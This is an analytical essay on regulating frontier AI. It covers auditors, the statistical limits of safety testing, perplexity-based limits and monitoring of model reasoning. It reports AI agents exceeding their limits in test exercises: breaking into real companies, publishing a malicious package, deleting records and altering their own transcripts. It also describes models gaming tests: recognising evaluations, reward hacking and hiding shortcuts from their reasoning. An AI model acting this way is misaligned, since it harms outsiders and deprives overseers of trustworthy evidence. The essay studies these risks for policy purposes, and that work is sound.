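Coglianese and Crum acknowledge that firms may "go through the motions", producing plans that nobody uses, and say that regulators will need audits to prevent this. But even a firm that sincerely follows every step of its plan can release a dangerous model if the plan is not good enough.

Suppose two developers build equally capable models and test them in the same way. They ask volunteers with no training in biology to carry out a harmless procedure that requires the same skills as making a dangerous virus. With either model's help, 30 percent of the volunteers succeed. One developer's framework treats anything above 25 percent as dangerous, so that developer must add safeguards before release. The other developer's threshold is 50 percent, so it releases its model without them. Both have complied with SB 53, and an auditor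 who compared each company's conduct with its own framework would pass both.

A plan can also omit a danger. Most of the meat plants that the US Department of Agriculture reviewed in depth had incomplete hazard analyses, even though meat processors had dealt with the same bacteria for generations. Frontier developers have to imagine what a new model might do, and their tests may fail to reveal it.

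Coglianese and Crum partly answer this objection by arguing that a regulator can oversee some systems more closely. If a system could do great harm, or if similar ones have misbehaved before, the regulator could require more frequent monitoring, fuller disclosure of test results, or even approval of the firm's plan. A regulator whose approval was required could reject the 50 percent threshold. The AI Office has something close to this power under the EU's rules, but California's attorney general does not appear to, because SB 53 lets each developer choose its threshold. The objection therefore applies much more strongly to SB 53 than to management-based rules in general.

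They could also reply that performance standards have the same weakness. Air bags that endangered children had passed the official test, and Virginia's 98 percent rule would have approved software that returned a stranger in most searches for people in some groups. A bad threshold is just as unsafe when a legislature sets it, but a public threshold is the same for every company, and outsiders can see it and argue about it before it takes effect.

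Management-based rules have worked in other fields, but that success may not carry over to frontier AI. Coglianese and Crum cite research that found less toxic air pollution in states that required factories to plan how to prevent it, and less foodborne illness after food safety planning became compulsory. Pollution and food poisoning are common enough for a government to measure them, notice that a plan is failing and require a better one. SB 53 covers catastrophes such as an incident that kills more than 50 people, and an incident like that might be the first clear evidence that a plan was inadequate.

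### Proposals for auditors and licensed verifiers

If developers write their own plans, it matters a great deal who reviews them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the White House accord has a serious gap because it requires independent assessments without defining who is qualified to do them or what counts as independent. Two companies could hire auditors of very different quality and both claim to have met the same commitment. An auditor might even assess controls it had helped design.

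Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their business relationships, published methods and independent reviews of their work. She also wants reports to state what the auditor did not examine, so that customers do not mistake approval of one safeguard for approval of the whole model. She runs a company that sells such audits and would benefit if the rules favoured established firms like hers, but the gap she describes is clear from the accord's wording.

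Another auditor makes a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that rules would also protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Coglianese and Lazer saw the same problem in food safety, where firms chose and paid their own inspectors. Without a common standard, a developer can save money and avoid unfavorable findings by hiring the least demanding auditor.

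One objection is that strict requirements would make audits too expensive for smaller developers. Desai replies that the requirements should depend on the risk. She also accepts that conventional auditors cannot do the job alone, since they can examine a company's controls and records but may not understand how a model behaves. Technical evaluators have the opposite weakness. A service from the main American accountants' body and a company called AIUC already combines an ordinary security audit with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

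Miles Brundage and colleagues propose a more demanding version in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Their auditors would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and also judge its systems and practices against outside standards. Using outside standards answers part of the objection about weak plans, because an auditor could report that a developer had followed its framework but that the framework was inadequate. The four proposed levels of assurance range from an audit over a limited period to continuous checks designed to work even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor.

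Such audits need deep access to confidential information, which companies may be reluctant to give. According to the proposal, publishing more documents cannot replace this access, because developers have legitimate reasons to keep some details secret and outsiders may lack the expertise to interpret them. An auditor could examine the details under secure conditions and publish only the conclusions. The public would then have to trust the auditor, as it must when the British Standards Institution examines a face recognition company's training data.

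Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark would give private verifiers more power and put them under closer government control. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they propose that a government decide what results it wants, license private organisations to achieve them, and require AI developers to hire one of those organisations. The organisations would compete to find the cheapest and most effective methods. This would keep the goals under public control while drawing on expertise that governments find hard to recruit.

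To prevent developers from all choosing the most lenient verifier, Hadfield and Clark say the government must supervise the verifiers and withdraw the licence of any that fails to achieve the required results. This is a stronger safeguard than the accord's, under which a company picks its own auditor and nobody can disqualify that auditor.

But the threat of losing a licence works only if the government can tell a good verifier from a bad one. For self-driving cars, it could compare the accident rates of the companies each verifier oversees. For frontier models that might help someone make a biological weapon, every verifier would have the same clean record until the first attack. The government would need to judge verifiers sooner, most likely by testing the models they had approved.

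## Can tests show that a frontier model is safe?

Several of these laws require developers to test their models, but a good result is worth only as much as the test behind it. NIST's test of face matchers was informative because it came close to meeting five conditions:

- The tester knows the right answer to every question.
- The product has one narrow task.
- The test cases resemble the product's real use.
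- The product behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it.
- Customers get the version that the tester examined, and it stays the same.

Even NIST's tests fell short on some of these, since most of the photographs were better than camera stills, and police software could update itself after the test. Tests of frontier models have trouble with all five.

### Right answers and narrow tasks

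Some tests of frontier models have an answer key. In a "capture the flag" exercise, the tester hides secret information on a computer, asks the model to break in and find it, and checks whether the model returns it.

A model's behavior in a test is harder to grade than a facial recognition result. NIST did not need weeks of study to decide whether a mugshot with the wrong name on it was a mistake. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into outsiders' computer systems during capture-the-flag exercises. At the time, it described them as closer to operational failures than to faults in the models. By September, after studying the same records further, it had concluded that the models had also behaved recklessly and interpreted evidence in a biased way. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant.

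Answer keys can be unreliable even for easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) set out to write questions that people find simple, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. After dropping the questions that people often got wrong, they had 251 groups of related questions. They then discarded 115 of these because an audit found ambiguous wording, a wrong reference answer or a similar fault.

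The range of tasks is a bigger problem. A face matcher compares photographs of faces, while a frontier model accepts almost any request, and success on one kind of request is weak evidence of success on another. Kelly and colleagues found that people and models tended to struggle with opposite kinds of question. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, but the models were relatively poor at counting objects. A tester therefore cannot assume that a model that passes a difficult logic exam can also count objects, as an employer could assume of a person.

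Long tasks make testing harder still, because each action changes the situation in which the model takes the next one. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions attacking the fictional company that the exercise had given it as a target. It then found a real company with a nearly identical name and attacked that instead. A tester who had stopped the run before that point would have seen nothing wrong.

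### Four simulated attacks that reached real systems

Anthropic's September assessment covers four incidents, including one that Anthropic missed in its first search. All four happened in exercises built by the same outside company. The model's instructions described its environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of work.

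- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
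- An internal research model wrongly concluded that it was working on a replica of the entire internet. It broke into an outside system but stopped after recognising that the system was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to give up eight times, but a second configuration mistake prevented it from ending the task, and it went on to break into an outsider's machine.

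Anthropic had audited its models before release, but the audits had not led it to expect behaviour this serious. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. The harm came from a case missing from the tests, as it did with early air bags.

Anthropic has since built a simulated version of the missing exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system, in 82 percent of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 percent of runs. The gap is large enough to suggest a real improvement. But the percentages do not predict how often these models would cause harm in ordinary work, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic does not know how often such conditions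 arise outside a test.

The new exercise also has a flaw that is hard to remove. Whenever a model did something severely harmful, it wrote in its reasoning that at least part of the situation was fake, and it was correct. The exercise therefore cannot show what the same model would do if it were convinced that everything was real.

Anthropic investigated this by changing some of the evidence in the records of the original incidents and letting the model continue from there. Stronger signs that the internet was real made little difference to Mythos 5 until the evidence was unambiguous, and then it stopped. Evidence that the target was real barely affected Opus 4.7, which acted against the real company in 69 percent of unmodified replays and in 67 percent when the researchers added a registration record showing a long-established business. A banner forbidding access cut this to 23 percent,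 and a firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero. A tester who varied only how real the target looked would have missed the changes that most affected Opus 4.7's behavior.

Running a test in the real world can make it more realistic, but it may also harm outsiders. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. Police trials of live facial recognition on real crowds carried the same risk.

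### Models that can recognise a test

The best-known products that behaved differently under test are the diesel cars Volkswagen sold in the United States. Their software used clues such as speed and the position of the steering wheel to detect an official emissions test, and turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency said that on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped expose the difference by driving some of the cars with portable measuring equipment.

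In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) warns that rules requiring certain results can work poorly when regulators cannot adequately define, measure or monitor performance. In Volkswagen's case, measurement failed even though the emissions limit was clear and the laboratory's instruments worked, because the results described only how the cars behaved in the laboratory.

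A frontier model can become good at recognising tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's deception required people to write software for it. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 models. The team included two researchers from the AI Security Institute.

The researchers collected 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed each record to a model and asked up to five questions about whether it came from a test. Each record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. They then calculated how often a randomly chosen test record would score higher than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.50 and perfect recognition 1.00.

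The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of the three companies scored highest in its family. Anthropic's scores rose from 0.76 to 0.89 and OpenAI's from 0.78 to 0.83. The newest models in the study, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, are several releases behind those on sale in December 2026, so today's models may well score higher.

These figures depend partly on the method. Using the same questions for every model, instead of choosing the best ones for each, could lower a model's score by up to 0.08. The source of the real records also affected the scores, because every model judged conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be more natural than the others. Li and colleagues corrected for both effects, but the exact scores are less certain than the finding that models do much better than chance.

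The study measured whether a model can recognise a test when asked. Unprompted, a model might never consider the question, or might consider it and behave no differently. Researchers can also count how often a model mentions during a test that it may be in one. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 system card (a technical report on a model) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which recorded a rise in such remarks from 20 to 80 percent during training. This count is a minimum, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

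Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 5 percent of real conversations on some topic, but recognises 80 percent of test conversations as tests and gives no dangerous advice in those. Testers will then see dangerous advice in only 1 percent of test conversations (20 percent of 5 percent). Running ten times as many would make that estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the true rate of 5 percent.

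The distortion can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that believes nobody can get hurt may do things in a simulation that it would not do elsewhere, and Anthropic's replays are consistent with this. Observation may also affect what models say. When researchers questioned Mythos 5 about its actions, it was more willing to admit possible harm if they told it that no outside observer would see the answer.

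The most dangerous mistake may be treating a real situation as a test. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, six models classified records of real coding work, and about half of their answers labelled the work as a test. Mythos 5 made the same mistake when it treated the real internet as a simulation. Volkswagen's software had to recognise laboratory tests correctly to cheat on them, but a model can cause real harm because it wrongly classifies its situation as a test.

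### The tested model and the model in use

In practice, models change quickly, although keeping one fixed should be the easiest condition to meet because a developer can store a finished model and run the same copy for years. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash while writing their questions. By the time they ran the full test, Google had withdrawn that model and was sending its users' requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

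Changing a model's settings can matter as much as changing the model. Developers let users choose how much reasoning a model does before it answers. In the same study, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 81 percent on a strict measure of consistency with high effort and 63 percent with low effort, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 68 and 35 percent. A certificate that named only the model would cover both settings, much as Virginia's approval of an algorithm covered any match threshold the police chose.

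Small changes in training can also have effects that tests are too imprecise to confirm. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised on tasks meant to teach it to respect boundaries. The version without this practice did slightly worse in safety tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers removing the practice tasks a mistake that probably made the model's behaviour worse.

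A test can also be harsher than real use. The models in the four incidents ran without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its products. Anthropic later found that the filters for Claude Fable 5, a generally available model, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. A certifier therefore has to say whether a result applies to the model alone or to the product with its filters. The distinction matters because someone who stole the model could run it without the filters.

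### Right once and right every time

Kelly and colleagues at Google built *Humanity's First Exam* to measure reliability on simple tasks. Its 544 questions form 136 groups of four. The questions in a group test the same skill but differ in details such as names or the layout of a picture. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times. From the results they calculated how often a model would get a single answer right, and how often it would get all 16 answers right if it answered each question in a group four times.

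| Model | Single answers right | Groups with all 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models, shown in the first five rows, got 96 to 98 percent of single answers right but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right every time. Claude Opus 5.5, which ranked 12th, was less than seven points behind the leader on single answers but 29 points behind on consistency.

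The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development, so these are not failure rates for everyday use. People answered 91 percent of the final set's original questions correctly. Small error rates matter to a certifier because they add up quickly. If a model scores 97 percent, a company that gives it dozens of simple steps to complete without supervision should expect some of them to go wrong.

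### How many clean results prove that a failure is rare

A safety test often has a different kind of result, in which nothing goes wrong at all. Suppose the true chance of failure in each trial is *p*, and the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect or predict another. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

A tester who sees no failures can ask how large *p* could be before such a clean result became surprising. By convention, "surprising" means a chance of less than 5 percent. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

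*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

This is the highest rate consistent with the clean result, at 95 percent confidence. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but the test cannot show that.

| Independent trials without a failure | The true failure rate could still be about |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,914 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The third row comes from a real test of the Cognitec software for the UK Police National Database. At its strictest setting, the software returned no false positives in 3,914 searches. If those searches were independent, the true false positive rate could still be as high as one in 1,300. The police run 25,000 searches a month, so they could get up to 19 false positives a month, even if their photographs were as clear as those in the laboratory test and their database were as small.

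But the searches were not independent, because they used about ten photographs of each of roughly 400 volunteers. If none of the custody photographs looks much like a particular volunteer, all ten searches for that person will probably be clean, so the last nine add little information. In the extreme case, if all ten searches always gave the same result, the test would amount to only 400 trials, and the limit would rise to about one in 130.

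The truth probably lies between these extremes, and statisticians have a standard formula for it. If each group contains *m* trials whose results have a correlation of *r*, then *n* trials are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,914 searches would be worth about 710, and the limit would be one in 240.

The same problem affects tests that give a model one prompt many times. In *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8 percent of individual answers right. If its answers had been independent, it would have got all 16 answers to the same question right about 70 percent of the time (0.978^16). It actually did so 92.4 percent of the time, because it nearly always got a given question right every time or wrong every time. Repeating a question therefore added almost no information.

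New wording helps more. Kelly and colleagues found correlations of only 0.09 to 0.20 between questions in the same group for the 12 best models, so by the formula their 544 questions gave as much information as roughly 340 to 430 independent ones. But even a weak correlation greatly reduces the information from a large group. If a tester generated 1,000 variations of one prompt and their results had a correlation of 0.1, they would give as much information as about ten independent prompts.

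If a model handled ten million requests a day, a harm that occurs once in a million uses would happen about ten times a day. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate was no higher than this, a tester would need three million independent trials without a failure. If each trial took ten hours, as the shortest of Anthropic's incidents did, the test would take 30 million hours of computer time. A large developer could run thousands of copies at once and finish within months. Inventing three million realistic situations that were not variations on a few themes would be much harder.

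Anthropic's incidents show how easily a smaller test could miss a real failure. The three in its July report involved six runs out of 141,006 that might have had internet access, or about one in 23,500. A tester who examined 1,000 of those runs at random would have had a 96 percent chance of finding none of the six. A wider search of some 481 million records, including training records, found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

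Yet Mythos 5 failed most of the time in the exercise that reproduced the conditions of the incidents. Its failures were rare overall because those conditions were rare. Testers therefore have reason to look for dangerous conditions deliberately instead of sampling at random. A low average failure rate also offers little protection against attackers, who can seek out those conditions and reuse any prompt that works.

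### What tests can establish

The best defence of testing is that it can reveal a danger even if it cannot prove safety. If a model breaks into a well-defended network during an exercise, that one success is enough to show the developer that it can. Capture-the-flag exercises help here because they have a known right answer, so nobody has to argue about the model's motives.

This also changes which measure of performance is relevant. Every model near the top of *Humanity's First Exam* could get at least one of 16 answers right in nearly every group of questions. That measure is too generous for a customer who wants reliable work, but it may be the right one for a regulator worried about hacking, because a criminal can try 16 times and needs to succeed only once.

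When testers don't find a dangerous ability, the result is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, the testers may have used the wrong methods to bring it out, or the model may have recognised the test and held back. Skilled testers with plenty of time are less likely to use the wrong methods, which is why Europe's Code of Practice asks evaluators to match the effort of a likely attacker. As models improve, evaluation awareness (their ability to recognise tests) makes it harder to rule out that they held back.

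Tests can also help show how changes in training affect a model's behavior. In a scenario based on an incident involving an OpenAI agent, none of Anthropic's current models attacked a simulated copy of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and data. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks did so in 38 percent of runs. This is good evidence that one kind of faulty training makes such attacks more likely, which a developer can act on, though it does not show that the ordinary models are safe.

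A sensible rule would therefore let a bad result block a release without treating a good result as proof of safety. This leaves open when a developer should proceed with a model that has passed every test so far.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

One answer is to limit how capable models become until people are better at overseeing them. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that developers use a measure called perplexity to help set common limits. Developers would commit not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone.

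Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, which a frontier model first learns to do during pretraining on an enormous collection of writing. To measure perplexity, a researcher gives the model a passage it has not seen and records the probability *p* it assigned to each word that came next. (Models predict fragments of words, but the principle is the same.) The loss is the average of −ln *p* across the passage, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss.

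Suppose a model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The average of −ln *p* is ln 4, so the perplexity is 4, which means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

As a measurement, perplexity meets several conditions that most safety tests fail. The right answer is the next word in the text, the task is narrow, and a tester can score millions of predictions with little effort. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that perplexity has also remained informative while many other benchmarks have become too easy, and that gains in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity have accompanied improvements in loss.

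On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, adopted the idea. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ" and wanted developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Their proposal names a measure but does not set a standard, because they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

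Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), describes them in detail.

The first is that loss ignores everything a model learns after pretraining. In a later stage called reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for solving problems, writing code and behaving as they want. Kaplan compared four OpenAI models using a combined score for overall ability:

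| Model | Combined ability score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 127 | About the same as o1 |
| o1 | 142.5 | About the same as GPT-4o |
| GPT-4.5 | 137 | Lower than o3 |
| o3 | 149 | Higher than GPT-4.5 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. This is strong evidence against using loss alone, but weaker evidence against Pachocki's proposal to set limits using perplexity "and other measurements". According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), he had also named advances outside pretraining as one of the difficulties.

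Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily cheat by changing the training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, give an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would easily spot that trick, but a developer might make subtler changes for honest reasons, and it would be unclear whether the developer had cheated.

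Under a perplexity limit, unlike in most product tests, a company would benefit from making its model look worse than it is, so auditors would need to look for hidden ability. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training methods and data, and also give the model some extra training to see whether its prediction suddenly improves. They think auditors might detect cheating this way, but they are not sure. They are more confident that a reasonable third party could make different companies' scores comparable by testing every model on the same texts.

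Third, Kaplan argues that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from their developers' intentions. If he is right, a rule meant to make development safer could shift it towards a riskier method. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of the recent incidents. Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI, but his company also depends on reinforcement learning, so the admission does not obviously serve its interests.

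Larsen and colleagues add that companies could keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force. Progress could then jump as soon as someone relaxed or broke the limit. They still support the proposal, because a delay would give safety researchers more time, and developers could add other limits later. This seems reasonable if the limit does slow development. But they also think it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for further training alone to produce an AI better than any human AI researcher. If so, the limit would come too late to prevent what worries them most.

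Kaplan wants developers to track three things alongside loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures relate more directly to the dangers a limit is meant to prevent, but they are harder to obtain. For example, a model that is good at evading monitoring may be equally good at hiding that ability from its testers.

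## Requirements on a model's reasoning and internal activity

If a model may be hiding an ability from its testers, a regulator could ask to see how the model reaches its outputs. No frontier AI law requires this kind of evidence, but recent research gives some idea of what a law could require.

Most frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called the chain of thought. A rule could require developers to keep this text readable, or to show that it reflects what drives the answer. A rule could instead require the model to pass an inspection of its activations, the numbers its network computes as it works.

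| Requirement | What an auditor would need to see | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning stays readable | Complete, unedited reasoning from many tasks, with a record of what the model then did | A competent reader cannot follow the text or use it to predict the model's actions |
| The reasoning reflects what drives the answer | The model itself, so that the auditor can change a prompt or a line of reasoning and run it again | A change alters the answer, but the reasoning never mentions it |
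| The internal activity passes inspection | The model's parameters and activations, and a tool for reading them with a known error rate | The tool finds a forbidden property, such as a sign of cheating or knowledge the developer said it had removed |

### Why written reasoning is evidence at all

The best-known argument for monitoring this text comes from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Security Institute and other organisations. The paper starts from the design of the Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all frontier models. A Transformer produces each word by passing information through a fixed stack of layers. Information from a late layer can return to an early one only through the words the model has written, which it reads back as input. Any calculation with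 more successive steps than the stack allows must therefore pass through the text, much as most people have to write down intermediate results when multiplying two long numbers.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning gives an auditor the most assurance about difficult tasks. Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks that a model cannot do without writing out its reasoning from tasks where it merely tends to write it out. A model would probably need long planning to copy itself to an outside computer unnoticed, so some of the plan should appear in the text. It might need no written reasoning to give a single line of dangerous medical advice. Monitoring can still catch some misbehaviour on easy tasks, but finding none is weak evidence of safety.

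Early results were encouraging. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reported that an older model, GPT-4o, could read the reasoning of a stronger one, o3-mini, and detect when it was exploiting flaws in coding tasks. In one trick, the model ended the tests early so that its program appeared to pass. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60 percent of these cases, while one that also read the reasoning caught 95 percent, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026).

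Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity to monitor models' written reasoning fragile because ordinary decisions by developers could end it. Models reason in understandable language largely because they first learned from human writing. Long training that rewards only correct answers could let this written reasoning drift from ordinary English. Developers could also adopt new designs in which models reason in numbers and write down little or nothing.

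### Keeping the reasoning readable

A readability rule is the easiest of these requirements to check. An auditor could show the model's reasoning to a person or another model and ask them to predict what the original model did next. If their predictions are no better with the reasoning than without it, the reasoning fails this check.

A failed prediction might not be the model's fault. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways monitoring can fail. The model's text may leave out the relevant information, it may contain the information in a form that is hard to understand, or it may be clear and the monitor may still get the answer wrong. A rule that counted only failed predictions would treat all three alike, so a developer could fail because its auditor used a poor monitor, or pass by hiring an auditor with a better one.

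The auditor also has to know that the text is genuine. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry (2026) reports in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that their evidence was mainly about 1,300 transcripts and a message board the agents had used. The agents had researched how to alter or delete their own transcripts, and METR found successful small alterations in about 7 percent of those it evaluated. It could not rule out that it had missed more skilful alterations. A rule that reasoning be readable would therefore also have to require the developer to store the reasoning where the model cannot change it.

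OpenAI says that its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. This is a developer's judgement in hindsight, but it is plausible. The monitor was not running at the time, and only a requirement to use it, not a rule about the model's reasoning, would have changed that.

### Testing whether the reasoning is faithful

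Readable reasoning can still be misleading. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested whether a model's reasoning includes what influenced its answer. The researchers slipped a hint about the answer into a question and, if the model switched its answer to match, checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only about one time in four, according to Naru News.

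An auditor can use this design without looking inside the network, because the change in the answer shows that the hint mattered. If the answer switches in 100 cases and the reasoning mentions the hint in 25, the other 75 are failures. But the auditor can test only for influences that somebody thought to plant. Korbak and colleagues also point out that such tests mostly use simple questions, which a model may be able to answer without writing out its reasoning. A poor score on these questions does not show that the reasoning would be equally misleading in a long cyberattack.

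One alternative they suggest is to alter a step in the reasoning and see whether the final answer changes. If an auditor alters a crucial step in 100 pieces of reasoning and the answer changes in 80, the answers probably depend heavily on the written reasoning. If the answer changes in only five, the written reasoning may have little effect.

More recent measurements are worrying. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As models improve, they can do more without written reasoning, so fewer dangerous tasks will require it.

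Another measurement is how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning, since a model with good control could more easily leave out something incriminating. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on a benchmark of this ability than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark did not exist yet, so a certificate issued then could not have covered the problem.

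The decline may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* found that adding an explicit training objective made models' reasoning more useful to monitors in a range of settings, and linked this improvement to gains in faithfulness. It does not establish whether the gains would survive further training or a model's attempts to evade monitoring.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that a developer resting its whole argument for safety on a model's written reasoning must also measure which dangerous tasks the model can do without it. Suppose a model completes 40 percent of a set of hacking tasks when it can reason in writing and 1 percent when it cannot. Nearly all of its successes then depend on text that a monitor can read. If a later version completes 35 percent without writing, the same monitor offers far less protection, even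 if the text is as clear as before. This check is a performance test, so a requirement on mechanism would still depend on testers bringing out everything the model can do. According to the roadmap, nobody can yet build a robust safety case of this kind.

### Google's accidental penalty on reasoning

A developer that finds evidence of cheating in a model's reasoning may be tempted to train the model not to write about it. Google did something similar by accident in a small training run that was not part of any production model, when a penalty meant to discourage reward hacking was also applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers.

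Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives several percentages for this run, which measure different things:

- The frequency of words related to hacking fell by 61 percent. This is a relative fall from the starting level, not a share of shortcuts.
- Features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26 percent more common, again relative to the start.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. The denominator is all the shortcuts it took at that stage of training, not all the tasks it attempted.

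Suppose, for example, that the model took 1,000 shortcuts in a set of tasks at the start, and that the number of shortcuts then rose by 26 percent, as the signs of them did.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Not mentioned in the reasoning | 112 (11.2%) | 459 (36.4%) |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |

On these assumptions, the number of unmentioned shortcuts quadruples, while the number of mentioned ones falls by only about 10 percent. That fall would be too small to explain the 61 percent fall in hacking-related words by itself. Perhaps the model also used fewer such words for each shortcut, or stopped discussing shortcuts that it decided against.

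A manager who tracked only those words would have seen a large improvement while the signs of cheating became more common. A monitor that relied on the model mentioning its shortcuts would have missed about one in nine of them at the start and more than one in three at the end.

Google also looked at a comparable run after it had hidden the reasoning, presumably from whatever calculated the reward, and the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although comparing two small runs cannot show how large the effect would be in a production model. OpenAI had seen a similar pattern in 2025. When researchers penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning, it cheated less often but did not stop, and it no longer mentioned cheating in its reasoning, according to Naru News. Google does not penalise what its models write in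 their reasoning, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the accident as an example of why.

### A process rule that protects a mechanism

A regulator could turn Google's policy into a rule that no developer may reward or penalise a model for the content of its reasoning. This would be a process requirement, because it governs how people train the model. An auditor would examine the code that calculates rewards and the logs of the text it received, and would not need to inspect the network itself. Any such reward or penalty would break the rule, whether or not it had changed the model. The rule's purpose would be to protect a mechanism, the link between the model's written reasoning and its computation. Detroit's settlement similarly forbids officers to mention a face match to a witness, in order to keep the witness's memory useful as evidence.

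The wording of a requirement would matter, because a ban on deliberately training a model's reasoning would not have prevented Google's accident, but a requirement to check the logs of every run might have.

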